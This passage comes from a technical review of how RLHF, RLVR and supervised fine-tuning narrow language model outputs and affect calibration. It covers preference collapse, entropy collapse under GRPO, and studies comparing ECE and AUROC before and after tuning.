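The last column of the table applies to right answers under RLVR, because a program gives all of them the same reward. The optimum keeps the original odds between them however small $\beta$ is. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a form of collapse too, since a right answer that was rare at the start stays rare. But the objective only preserves an imbalance that the base model already had, so if a model uses fewer correct methods after RLVR than before, the optimum can't be the reason.

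### Preference collapse

The formula has an awkward consequence when people disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a question on which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. RLHF usually assumes that the share of raters who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}$$

so a perfect reward model would score the two answers 0.04 apart. Without a penalty, the trained model always gives the majority's answer. With a KL penalty, and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the majority's answer has a probability of 51% at $\beta=1$, 60% at $\beta=0.1$ and 98% at $\beta=0.01$. Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. If the starting model already favours one side, its bias carries over as well, even at $\beta=1$.

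Outputs narrow in this way even when the reward model is accurate, although earlier explanations often blamed a faulty one. Stopping training early reduces the narrowing but doesn't remove it, because training still moves the model toward the same optimum.

They propose rewarding the entropy of the output instead of penalizing distance from the starting model. The optimal output distribution is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which matches the raters' split exactly. In experiments on two small models, a version of this method brought the models' preferences 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's than standard RLHF did, measured by KL divergence. The method would help a model represent divided opinion, but it wouldn't calibrate answers to factual questions, because the share of raters who prefer an answer isn't the probability that it is true.

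Other objectives lead to other distributions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes narrowing to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the model gives answers in proportion to their rewards. In the two-answer example, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, so the model would answer A 60% of the time and its samples would be calibrated. However, it would be less accurate, answering correctly on 52% of runs instead of the 60% it could get by always answering A.

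GX-Chen and colleagues aim for equal probabilities among all good answers. For every answer $y$ with a reward above a threshold, they replace the reward with

$$R(z)+\beta\,\big(\ln\pi_0(z)-\ln\pi_0(y)\big)$$

where $z$ is a good answer that the starting model already favours. The extra term exactly offsets the starting odds. They report higher quality and more diversity for both language models and models that design molecules. But the method spreads probability only over answers that the reward counts as good, so it doesn't bring back doubt about whether an answer is right.

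### Raters who prefer familiar text

Even when two answers are equally good, raters may not score them equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people systematically prefer typical text, for reasons that psychologists have long studied, such as the tendency to find easily processed statements more truthful. They model the reward as

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$$

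where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings, choosing pairs in which both answers had the same score for correctness. They then checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. It was positive with either of two base models as the measure of typicality, at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

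Putting this reward into the KL optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Since $\gamma$ is greater than 1 for any positive $\alpha$, the bias favours whichever of two equally good answers was already more likely under the base model. With $\alpha=0.57$, two such answers that started at 60% and 40% would end up at 65% and 35% with $\beta=1$, and at 94% and 6% with $\beta=0.1$. These figures are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ using average log probabilities per token and a helpfulness scale that may differ from a reward model's. The regression also controls only for correctness, and typical answers may be easier to read, so $\alpha$ may partly reflect a preference for clear writing rather than a bias.

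If this is the main cause, the narrowing should be unusually easy to reverse. When the candidate answers are equally good and each is a single token, raising their probabilities to the power $\gamma$ has the same effect as multiplying their logits by $\gamma$, so a temperature of $\gamma$ undoes it. The temperature of 2.5 that suited Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF models would correspond to $\alpha$ being 1.5 times $\beta$. Differences in true reward add a separate factor that changing the temperature can't remove. The theory also can't explain narrowing under RLVR, where a program grades the outputs without judging their prose style.

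Data can narrow a model's outputs in other ways. Developers often supply only one worked solution per problem for supervised fine-tuning, which leaves out many valid approaches. *PRISM* notes that adding more solutions isn't enough if training then concentrates on one of them. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an online overview, says that so much text now comes from ChatGPT that even models without RLHF imitate its narrow style. The overview offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, since developers such as the OLMo team already use model-written answers as preference data.

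### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues also devised a remedy, called Verbalized Sampling, that requires no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. They reason that a tuned model still gives its most typical response to any prompt, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list.

In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level from direct prompting and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more. When asked directly to name a US state, models repeatedly named a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead wrote down probabilities for the states, their averages over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in a large pre-training corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

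Asking for probabilities may not explain why Verbalized Sampling increases diversity. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for many answers, using questions that have many valid answers. With up to 100 answers per question, the simple request covered 92.4% of the possible answers for Llama 8B and 92.8% for GPT-4o, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89.3% and 77.6%. Zhang and colleagues did find that Verbalized Sampling had an advantage over plain lists in creative writing, so the result may depend on the task.

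Either way, a tuned model can still produce alternatives it rarely gives when asked for one answer. This supports the view that information survives tuning, though being able to produce several valid answers is different from being uncertain about a wrong one. For a factual question, using the prompt amounts to asking for several guesses with a confidence for each, which Tian and colleagues had already found to improve GPT-4's calibration.

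### The dispute over text-davinci-002

People can easily blame the wrong stage of training for narrow outputs. In 2022, users of OpenAI's models noticed that text-davinci-002 often gave nearly the same reply every time. For example, when they asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Many of them wrongly assumed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF and took its behaviour as evidence of what RLHF does.

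In late November 2022, OpenAI's documentation showed that text-davinci-002 had been trained by supervised fine-tuning, not by reinforcement learning as had been assumed. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. When researchers repeated the random-number test on text-davinci-003, it didn't settle on 97. Across several such prompts, they found that the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. They had first used davinci as the base model, but corrected the comparison because both tuned models came from code-davinci-002.

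Some argued from this that supervised fine-tuning causes more collapse than RLHF, since RLHF uses a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. But users who wrote poetry with both models found text-davinci-003 much narrower, because it kept rhyming even when they told it not to. The two observations are compatible because a model can have many options for each word and still end every poem the same way. Entropy at a single token is therefore a poor measure of how narrow whole texts are.

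The correction also doesn't rule out reward as a cause, because training a model to imitate top-rated outputs is itself a way of optimizing for ratings. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, and labellers give full marks to 30% of the A answers and 10% of the B answers. The answers with full marks are then 82% A. If the developer trains on them, samples again and repeats the selection, the next set is 93% A. The loss is the ordinary one for supervised fine-tuning, but the selection has already narrowed the data. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as approximating a target distribution that favours high rewards. OpenAI also took the outputs from its whole range of models, so some may have come from models whose outputs had already narrowed.

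Asking what the training examples contain and how the developer chose them is therefore more useful than asking whether the developer used SFT or RLHF. SFT did little damage to calibration in Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral comparison, but it might have done more with different examples.

### How the update rule adds to narrowing

Training may change the odds between equally good answers, even though the KL optimum preserves them. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 50% of the time, by another 30% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 20%. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.8. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus that average, which is 0.2 for both correct methods and −0.8 for the error.

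In the simplest case, where each answer has its own logit, an average update changes the logit in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage:

| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct method | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Second correct method | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Error | 0.20 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

The first method gains more probability only because the model tries it more often. If training continues without a KL penalty until only 1% of answers are wrong, the first method's probability will be 78% and the second's 21%. The ratio between them rises from 1.7 to 3.8, although both methods earn the same reward. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, the penalty does little to lower this ratio.

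A forum essay, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, makes a related argument and proposes a rule that gives any one action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) directly tested how reinforcement affects entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of RLVR. Entropy fell to 0.015 when they used only tokens with zero or positive advantages, and was 0.88 when they used only tokens with zero or negative advantages. Rewarding a likely token takes probability from the alternatives, and penalizing it does the reverse.

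Narrowing also spreads to prompts outside the training set. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell on unrelated prompts, though by less than on maths. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) suggests that this happens because a model's hidden states for different contexts tend to point in similar directions, so an update that makes a token more likely in one context tends to make it more likely in others. In two small models, hidden states for unrelated contexts had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction. Tomihari proves that one of the update's two components always gives its largest boost to the token the model sampled, whatever the new context. The other component can distinguish contexts better and may counteract this, so the proof identifies a tendency but not its strength.

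### Dividing by the standard deviation

One step in GRPO can produce overconfidence even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. For attempt $i$ in a group, GRPO computes the advantage as

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this on events that happen with some probability. The model states the probability, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

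Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of a group's predictions are 0.7 and half are 0.9. If the event happens, the reward for 0.9 is 0.25 higher than the reward for 0.7, and if it doesn't, the reward is 1.10 lower. On average, 0.9 gets about 0.15 less, so the raw rewards correctly favour 0.7. But when a group has two equally common rewards, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation always turns them into +1 and −1, however large the gap between them. This removes the extra penalty for a confident error. The 0.9 prediction now gets an advantage of +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4. Training therefore favours 0.9 over 0.7, and by the same reasoning it favours 0.99 over 0.9.

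Bereket and Leskovec's results match this. On synthetic data with 20 categories of event, GRPO ended up predicting the highest available probability for every category above 50% and the lowest for every category below. They then trained Qwen3 4B to predict whether switching down a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using results from real experiments:

| Training | ECE, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
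|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO, an older algorithm | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was almost the same in every case, at about 75% on the synthetic data and 67% or 68% on the genes, so a developer who tracked only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the problem. Removing the division is a trivial code change. This is the clearest example of an optimizer causing overconfidence that the objective doesn't call for.

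This finding concerns stated probabilities, though, and doesn't transfer directly to ordinary RLVR. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes how much weight each problem gets but not which answers the update favours. The finding matters most to developers who want to reward calibrated confidence, as Damani and colleagues do. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar distortion for the Brier score, so standard GRPO could undo much of the benefit of adding such a reward.

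### Clipping, repeated updates and training data

Clipping is one of three other influences on entropy under RLVR that Jin and colleagues identified. It is a safeguard that stops a single batch of data from changing the model too much. Once a token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, the algorithm ignores further increases. A token at 0.8 can therefore rise to 0.96, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, which makes it hard for rare tokens to catch up. Raising the limit to 1.28 prevented collapse and even increased entropy during training. Relaxing the corresponding limit on decreases lowered entropy, because unlikely tokens could then lose probability faster. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, clipping caused no systematic bias in stated probabilities, so a setting that affects variety in the text need not affect stated confidence.

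Outputs also narrow more when the algorithm updates the model more times on each batch before drawing new answers. Entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. The extra updates improved average maths accuracy by less than a percentage point.

Less varied training problems also led to lower entropy. Jin and colleagues compared subsets of the same size, some drawn at random and others chosen so that the problems in them were more alike. The more uniform subsets gave lower entropy at every size but one, and smaller subsets gave lower entropy than larger ones. A model trained on about 600 problems was still roughly as accurate as one trained on 17,000. A developer who cuts the training set to save money could therefore make the model's outputs less varied without seeing any loss in accuracy.

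### Training that preserves entropy

If narrowing were the price of better answers, methods that prevent it should reduce accuracy. On maths they don't. Jin and colleagues tried several, including an adaptive bonus that switches on whenever entropy drops below its level before training. They also developed a method that gives less weight to tokens with positive advantages when entropy is too low. Accuracy here is the average over 64 attempts per problem:

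| Training of Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Entropy | Maths accuracy | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 3.6% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 7.9% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 12.4% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 5.9% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 6.3% |
| Less weight on positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7% | 6.9% |
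| Only zero or negative advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 3.6% |

Entropy varied about fiftyfold among the trained models, but maths accuracy varied by only three points. The model in the last row made most of its gains in maths without any reinforcement of its successes.

The coding results are less favourable. The models were trained only on maths problems, and coding improved most where entropy was lowest. Much of this difference disappears with more attempts. When one success in 64 attempts was enough, the model with the adaptive bonus solved 32% of the coding problems and the narrowest GRPO model in the table solved 35%. Narrowing seems to have made the model more consistent at coding without greatly extending what it could solve. That consistency still benefits a user who sees only one answer, so developers have a reason to accept some loss of entropy.

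More recent methods control entropy token by token. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, estimate whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy. In ordinary GRPO, the decreases outweighed the increases from the start, and entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps. Their method multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1+\lambda$ and those that lower it by $1-\lambda$, with

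$$\lambda=\frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

where $U$ is the total expected increase in the batch and $D$ is the total expected decrease. If $D$ is 3 and $U$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5.

On six sets of maths problems, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math 7B to 52.4%, compared with 45.5% for GRPO. Most of the gain came from drawing fresh answers before every update, since GRPO with that change reached 50.1% even though its entropy still collapsed. Preserving entropy added the remaining 2.3 points. The collapse also suggests that making fewer updates per batch doesn't reliably keep entropy up, although Jin and colleagues measured higher entropy with fewer updates. The two teams' results may differ because they used different learning rates and other settings.

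Higher entropy doesn't always produce useful variety. When Xu and colleagues added a fixed entropy bonus to GRPO, entropy grew out of control late in training. On a set of hard competition problems, the model found a correct answer within 32 attempts 50% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary GRPO and 62% for the balanced method. Much of the added randomness evidently produced bad answers.

*PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore encourages entropy mainly where several likely tokens compete, since those choices are more likely to determine which solution the model attempts. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained this way, a majority vote over 8 to 32 samples per problem was right on 41.6% of problems on average, compared with 35.5% for GRPO and 38.7% for a method that adjusts entropy without regard to position. Individual samples were only slightly more accurate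 than with that last method (32.7% against 32.4%).

Voting across samples can become more accurate, even if individual samples don't, when wrong answers become less likely to match. If that happened here, an overseer could also catch more of the model's errors by looking for disagreement between samples. But Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, and "calibration" in their full title refers to adjusting entropy, so the benefit to oversight is only an inference.

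### Whether lost entropy means lost information about errors

Jin and colleagues ran a more direct test of the link between entropy and errors. They trained the same model four times, changing only a coefficient that rewards or penalizes entropy. One run used a coefficient of −0.001, which pushes entropy down. The others used 0 (ordinary GRPO), 0.001 and 0.002. For each trained model, they compared the average per-token log probability of right responses with that of wrong ones.

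Before training, correct responses generally had higher log probabilities than incorrect ones. Ordinary GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the gap was smaller in the run that suppressed entropy and larger in the two runs that encouraged it. The more entropy a model lost, the less its log probabilities distinguished correct responses from incorrect ones.

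This is stronger evidence than a comparison of a model before and after tuning, because only one setting changed and the effect grew with it. In a before-and-after comparison, the data, the objective and the model's ability all change at once. The result also means a developer can reduce the damage without giving up RLVR. However, the test covered one 7-billion-parameter maths model, and its score was an average over every token in a long response, so a wrong final answer could have had little influence on it.

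A smaller gap between right and wrong answers doesn't necessarily make them harder to rank, because the spread within each group may shrink too. Ranking gets harder only if the gap shrinks proportionally more than the spread, so that the two groups overlap more.

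## Whether token probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones

Most studies that compare token probabilities before and after tuning measure calibration, and nearly all of them find that it gets worse. This doesn't help much in choosing between the views above, because poorly calibrated probabilities can still rank right answers above wrong ones. Few studies also measure ranking, and their results are more mixed.

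### Calibration before and after tuning

The best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 a subset of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter from A to D. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. The model's ability hardly changed, since its average score over a set of exams was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards.

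These errors look small partly because OpenAI binned all four options of each question, not just the chosen one. Suppose a model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and its choice is right 85% of the time. For the chosen option alone, ECE is 0.12. Each rejected option is right 5% of the time, so its probability is off by only 0.04. Three quarters of the binned options are rejected ones, so the ECE over all four is 0.06.

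In this simple case one measure is half the other, but the ratio isn't fixed in general. A bin of probabilities around 0.3 can mix the chosen options of hard questions with the rejected options of other questions, and their errors may cancel. GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 therefore can't be compared directly with an ECE for the chosen answer alone.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, used the chosen answer alone. They compared the base and instruct versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their tests were ARC-Easy (grade-school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The confidence was the chosen answer's share of the probability that the model gave to all the options. They also showed each model its chosen answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. All figures are percentages, with the base model first:

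| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 6.9 → 11.3 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 8.4 → 10.2 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
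| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 1.6 → 12.7 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 5.1 → 15.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 7.7 → 11.5 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

Token probabilities became less calibrated in all nine cases. The clearest examples are Qwen and Mistral on MMLU, where accuracy changed by a tenth of a point while expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 17 and 21 points, respectively. The changes on ARC-Easy were much smaller.

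Stated confidence became better calibrated in six of the nine cases, but this doesn't mean the models had learned to recognise their errors. The tuned Llama's stated confidence averaged 90% on ARC-Easy, 92% on MMLU and 91% on CommonsenseQA, although its accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. Its ECE was low on ARC-Easy mainly because the test was easy enough that its accuracy came close to 90%. The base version's stated confidence on that test was about 49%, which was far too low.

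Proskurina and colleagues also sampled five written explanations for each question. After tuning, the five were more similar in wording in all nine cases, but this increase wasn't consistently associated with changes in calibration. An overseer therefore can't use the similarity of a model's explanations to judge how much its calibration has worsened.

Larger models show the same loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs on MMLU, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They ran each tuned model twice, once with a plain prompt and once with its chat template, the fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant:

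| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Error rate, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

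Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their bins as covering all four options, like OpenAI's, but their figures appear to cover only the chosen answer. The tuned Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 42% of questions, and its published ECE is 0.42. If it had been certain every time, its ECE would have been 0.42 for the chosen answer alone and 0.21 over all four options.

The last column roughly shows how extreme the probabilities became, since a model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. ECE almost equals the error rate for both tuned Gemma models but is only about half of it for the two Llama models, so an operator can expect much more usable variation in the Llama models' scores. The larger model in each family had the lower ECE after tuning, but it also made fewer errors, which left less room for overconfidence.

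### Ranking before and after tuning

The Brier score also got worse in all six pairs, but this can happen even when the ranking hasn't changed. In the earlier example, where tuning raised confidences of 0.6 and 0.9 but left AUROC at 0.70, the Brier score rises from 0.165 to 0.242. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured a rise of about the same size for Qwen3 4B, from 0.171 to 0.246.

Tian and colleagues compared the free-form answers of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. They found that RLHF generally worsened both the ECE of the log probabilities and what they call AUC, which is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, not AUROC. If a score ranks answers at random, accuracy is the same at every level of coverage, so the area equals the model's accuracy. With such a score, a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% would lower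 AUC from 0.6 to 0.5. The drop in AUC could therefore mean that ranking got worse, that the chat model answered fewer questions correctly, or both.

The most useful evidence comes from Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, and reported ECE and AUROC for each. Six sizes of Qwen3 appear in both base and post-trained versions. These are the results for token probabilities, with the base model first:

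| Qwen3 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 27.5% → 24.8% | 0.546 → 0.579 | 0.575 → 0.570 |
| 1.7B | 37.4% → 39.9% | 0.435 → 0.539 | 0.560 → 0.616 |
| 4B | 52.6% → 52.9% | 0.324 → 0.418 | 0.573 → 0.654 |
| 8B | 55.6% → 58.7% | 0.310 → 0.363 | 0.565 → 0.572 |
| 14B | 59.3% → 63.2% | 0.270 → 0.292 | 0.595 → 0.700 |
| 30B | 60.4% → 66.2% | 0.253 → 0.269 | 0.558 → 0.733 |

After post-training, token probabilities were less well calibrated at every model size, but they were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones at every size except the smallest. Tao and colleagues write that post-training lowered expected calibration error (ECE) under all three of their methods, but their own results show that it rose for token probabilities. Ranking improved greatly in the 14B and 30B models. In the 30B model, a right answer outscored a wrong one 56% of the time before post-training,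 barely better than chance, and 73% of the time afterward.

This result goes against the claim that tuning destroys the signal, but it depends on how the researchers computed the score. They averaged token probabilities over the whole response, including both a short explanation and the chosen letter. A base model can word an explanation in many ways, so its average may reflect the wording more than the answer. Tuning removes much of that variety, so the remaining uncertainty may relate more to the answer. If so, tuning made the average a better measure without necessarily making the model better at recognising its errors.

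The results for other base models fit this explanation. Using the same score, the base version of Mistral Small 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The researchers dropped responses from which they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence, 17% of the total on average, so the base and tuned results may cover somewhat different questions. Even so, an operator whose monitor already averages over whole responses would have seen it rank answers better after tuning.

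The probability of the answer letter alone can also remain informative in tuned models. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, yet average AUROC was 0.817 for Llama 3 70B and 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo. More accurate models were better at separating right answers from wrong ones (accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.83), but calibration error had no clear relation to accuracy (−0.21).

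Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts uncertainty information but doesn't erase it. Their results support only part of this, because they tested no base models. An AUROC of 0.82 means that a tuned model has a lot of uncertainty information, but its base version might have scored 0.82 or 0.90, so we can't tell whether tuning removed any.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They measured the probabilities that base, instruct and reasoning models assign to answer letters on four tests, ranging from general knowledge to graduate-level science. Many instruct models put nearly all the probability on one letter, whatever the question. They call this polarization, and argue that such a model's probabilities no longer separate right answers from wrong ones at all, so no later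 adjustment can restore that ability.

Their charts support the first part of this argument better than the second. With ten bins, 0.96 and 0.9999 fall in the same bin, and errors could still be concentrated at its lower end. Müller and colleagues computed AUROC but chose not to use it as a criterion, so the argument rests on the shape of the distribution. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model is a counterexample, because its token probabilities were far too high but still ranked answers well above chance. The best evidence that token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones less well is still the narrowing gap in Jin and colleagues' controlled experiment, but a narrower gap doesn't prove that ranking got worse.

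These studies usually find that ECE worsens after tuning, but they give no good reason to assume that AUROC falls too. They suggest that token probabilities still carry information about which answers are right, though in a distorted form, at least for multiple-choice questions. There is too little evidence to establish this for free-form answers. Even for multiple choice, the clearest before-and-after figures come from one model family and one averaging method.

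### Why the results differ

A single letter, a whole explanation and a free answer give different kinds of token probability, and tuning may affect each differently. Reasoning made the final answer's probability less reliable in Welch and colleagues' tests, but it made the average token probability over the whole response more reliable in Tao and colleagues' tests. When Tao and colleagues switched on reasoning in the tuned 30B Qwen3 model, AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.791 and ECE fell from 0.269 to 0.080. Accuracy also rose from 66% to 86%, which would lower the ECE of an overconfident model even if its confidence stayed the same.

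**Prompt template.** In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, tuning raised expected calibration error by 0.131 on average, and the chat template added another 0.027. The template mattered more for the Llama models, where it accounted for about half of the total increase in the 8B model and slightly more than half in the 70B model. A study that tests a base model with a plain prompt and a tuned model with a template therefore measures the combined effect of tuning and the template.

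Base models are also sensitive to prompts. Müller and colleagues had to leave out the base version of Gemma 3 27B because none of the answer letters were among its 20 most likely next tokens, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got 73% accuracy from the same model with a simpler prompt. A base model's token probabilities may therefore look poor only because the prompt didn't get it to answer with a letter.

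The template can also change how a model judges an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models a question with a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. The proposed answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's. Confidence in the same answer averaged 16 percentage points higher when it appeared in the assistant's turn. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced ECE by about 0.10 on average, with no retraining. They didn't report AUROC, so some of the gain may have come from lowering every score rather than from better separating right answers from wrong ones.

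**Difficulty.** Müller and colleagues found much higher ECE on maths problems and graduate-level science than on MMLU. In the letter-probability version of the test, instruct models had to choose a letter without writing out any working, so they could often do little more than guess on hard problems. An overconfident model's confidence can also exceed its accuracy by more when its accuracy is low, which helps explain why Proskurina and colleagues saw small changes on ARC-Easy, where the models were right about 80% of the time.

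AUROC compares the confidence of a model's right answers with that of its wrong ones, so it can fall because tuning changes which answers are wrong. Suppose a base model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, all with a confidence of 0.9. Of its 40 errors, 20 have a confidence of 0.5 and 20 have 0.9, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. If tuning corrects the 20 low-confidence errors and raises their confidence to 0.9, all 100 answers have the same confidence and AUROC falls to 0.5. The overseer is no worse off, because the 20 remaining errors were just as hard to catch before tuning.

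The opposite can also happen if tuning corrects the confident errors and leaves the doubtful ones. In Tao and colleagues' results, the 4B model's accuracy barely changed, from 52.6% to 52.9%, but its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.654, so a shrinking set of errors probably doesn't explain the rise. A stricter test would compare the two versions only on questions where they choose the same answer. Proskurina and colleagues applied that restriction when they compared the wording of explanations, but not when they compared calibration.

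ECE can also stay the same when a model's confidence rises, if its accuracy rises too. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that answer questions about images and found no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning. On one test, Qwen-VL's average confidence rose from 0.48 to 0.63 when its developers turned it into a chat model, but its accuracy rose from 50% to 61%, and ECE stayed at 0.07.

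Models of similar ability can differ widely in how well their probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. In Plaut and colleagues' tests, SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were both right on 67% of questions, but their AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.76. Nakkiran and colleagues found that Mistral was worse calibrated after DPO than after SFT alone, which suggests that the training objective is part of the reason.

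Even models from one company can behave differently. Mistral's instruct models were the exception to polarization in Müller and colleagues' study, but Proskurina and colleagues measured the largest rise in ECE on MMLU in the instruct version of Mistral 7B. Müller and colleagues used newer and mostly larger Mistral models and a prompt with three worked examples, so either the training or the prompt could explain the difference.

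Results for reasoning models differed by developer. The probabilities that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral assigned to the answer letters were as polarized as those of instruct models. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models spread their probability more widely over the options and were calibrated about as well as base models, or better. Müller and colleagues noticed that gpt-oss and Magistral picked an option early in their reasoning, whereas Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept comparing alternatives.

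They suggest that training caused the difference, but they couldn't test this because the developers haven't published enough about their methods. The DeepSeek-R1 models in the study were Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's written reasoning. This is a form of SFT, which fits the theory that log loss preserves calibration. But these models and Qwen3 also had the longest reasoning, so the style of reasoning may matter more than the loss.

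### Models without a public base version

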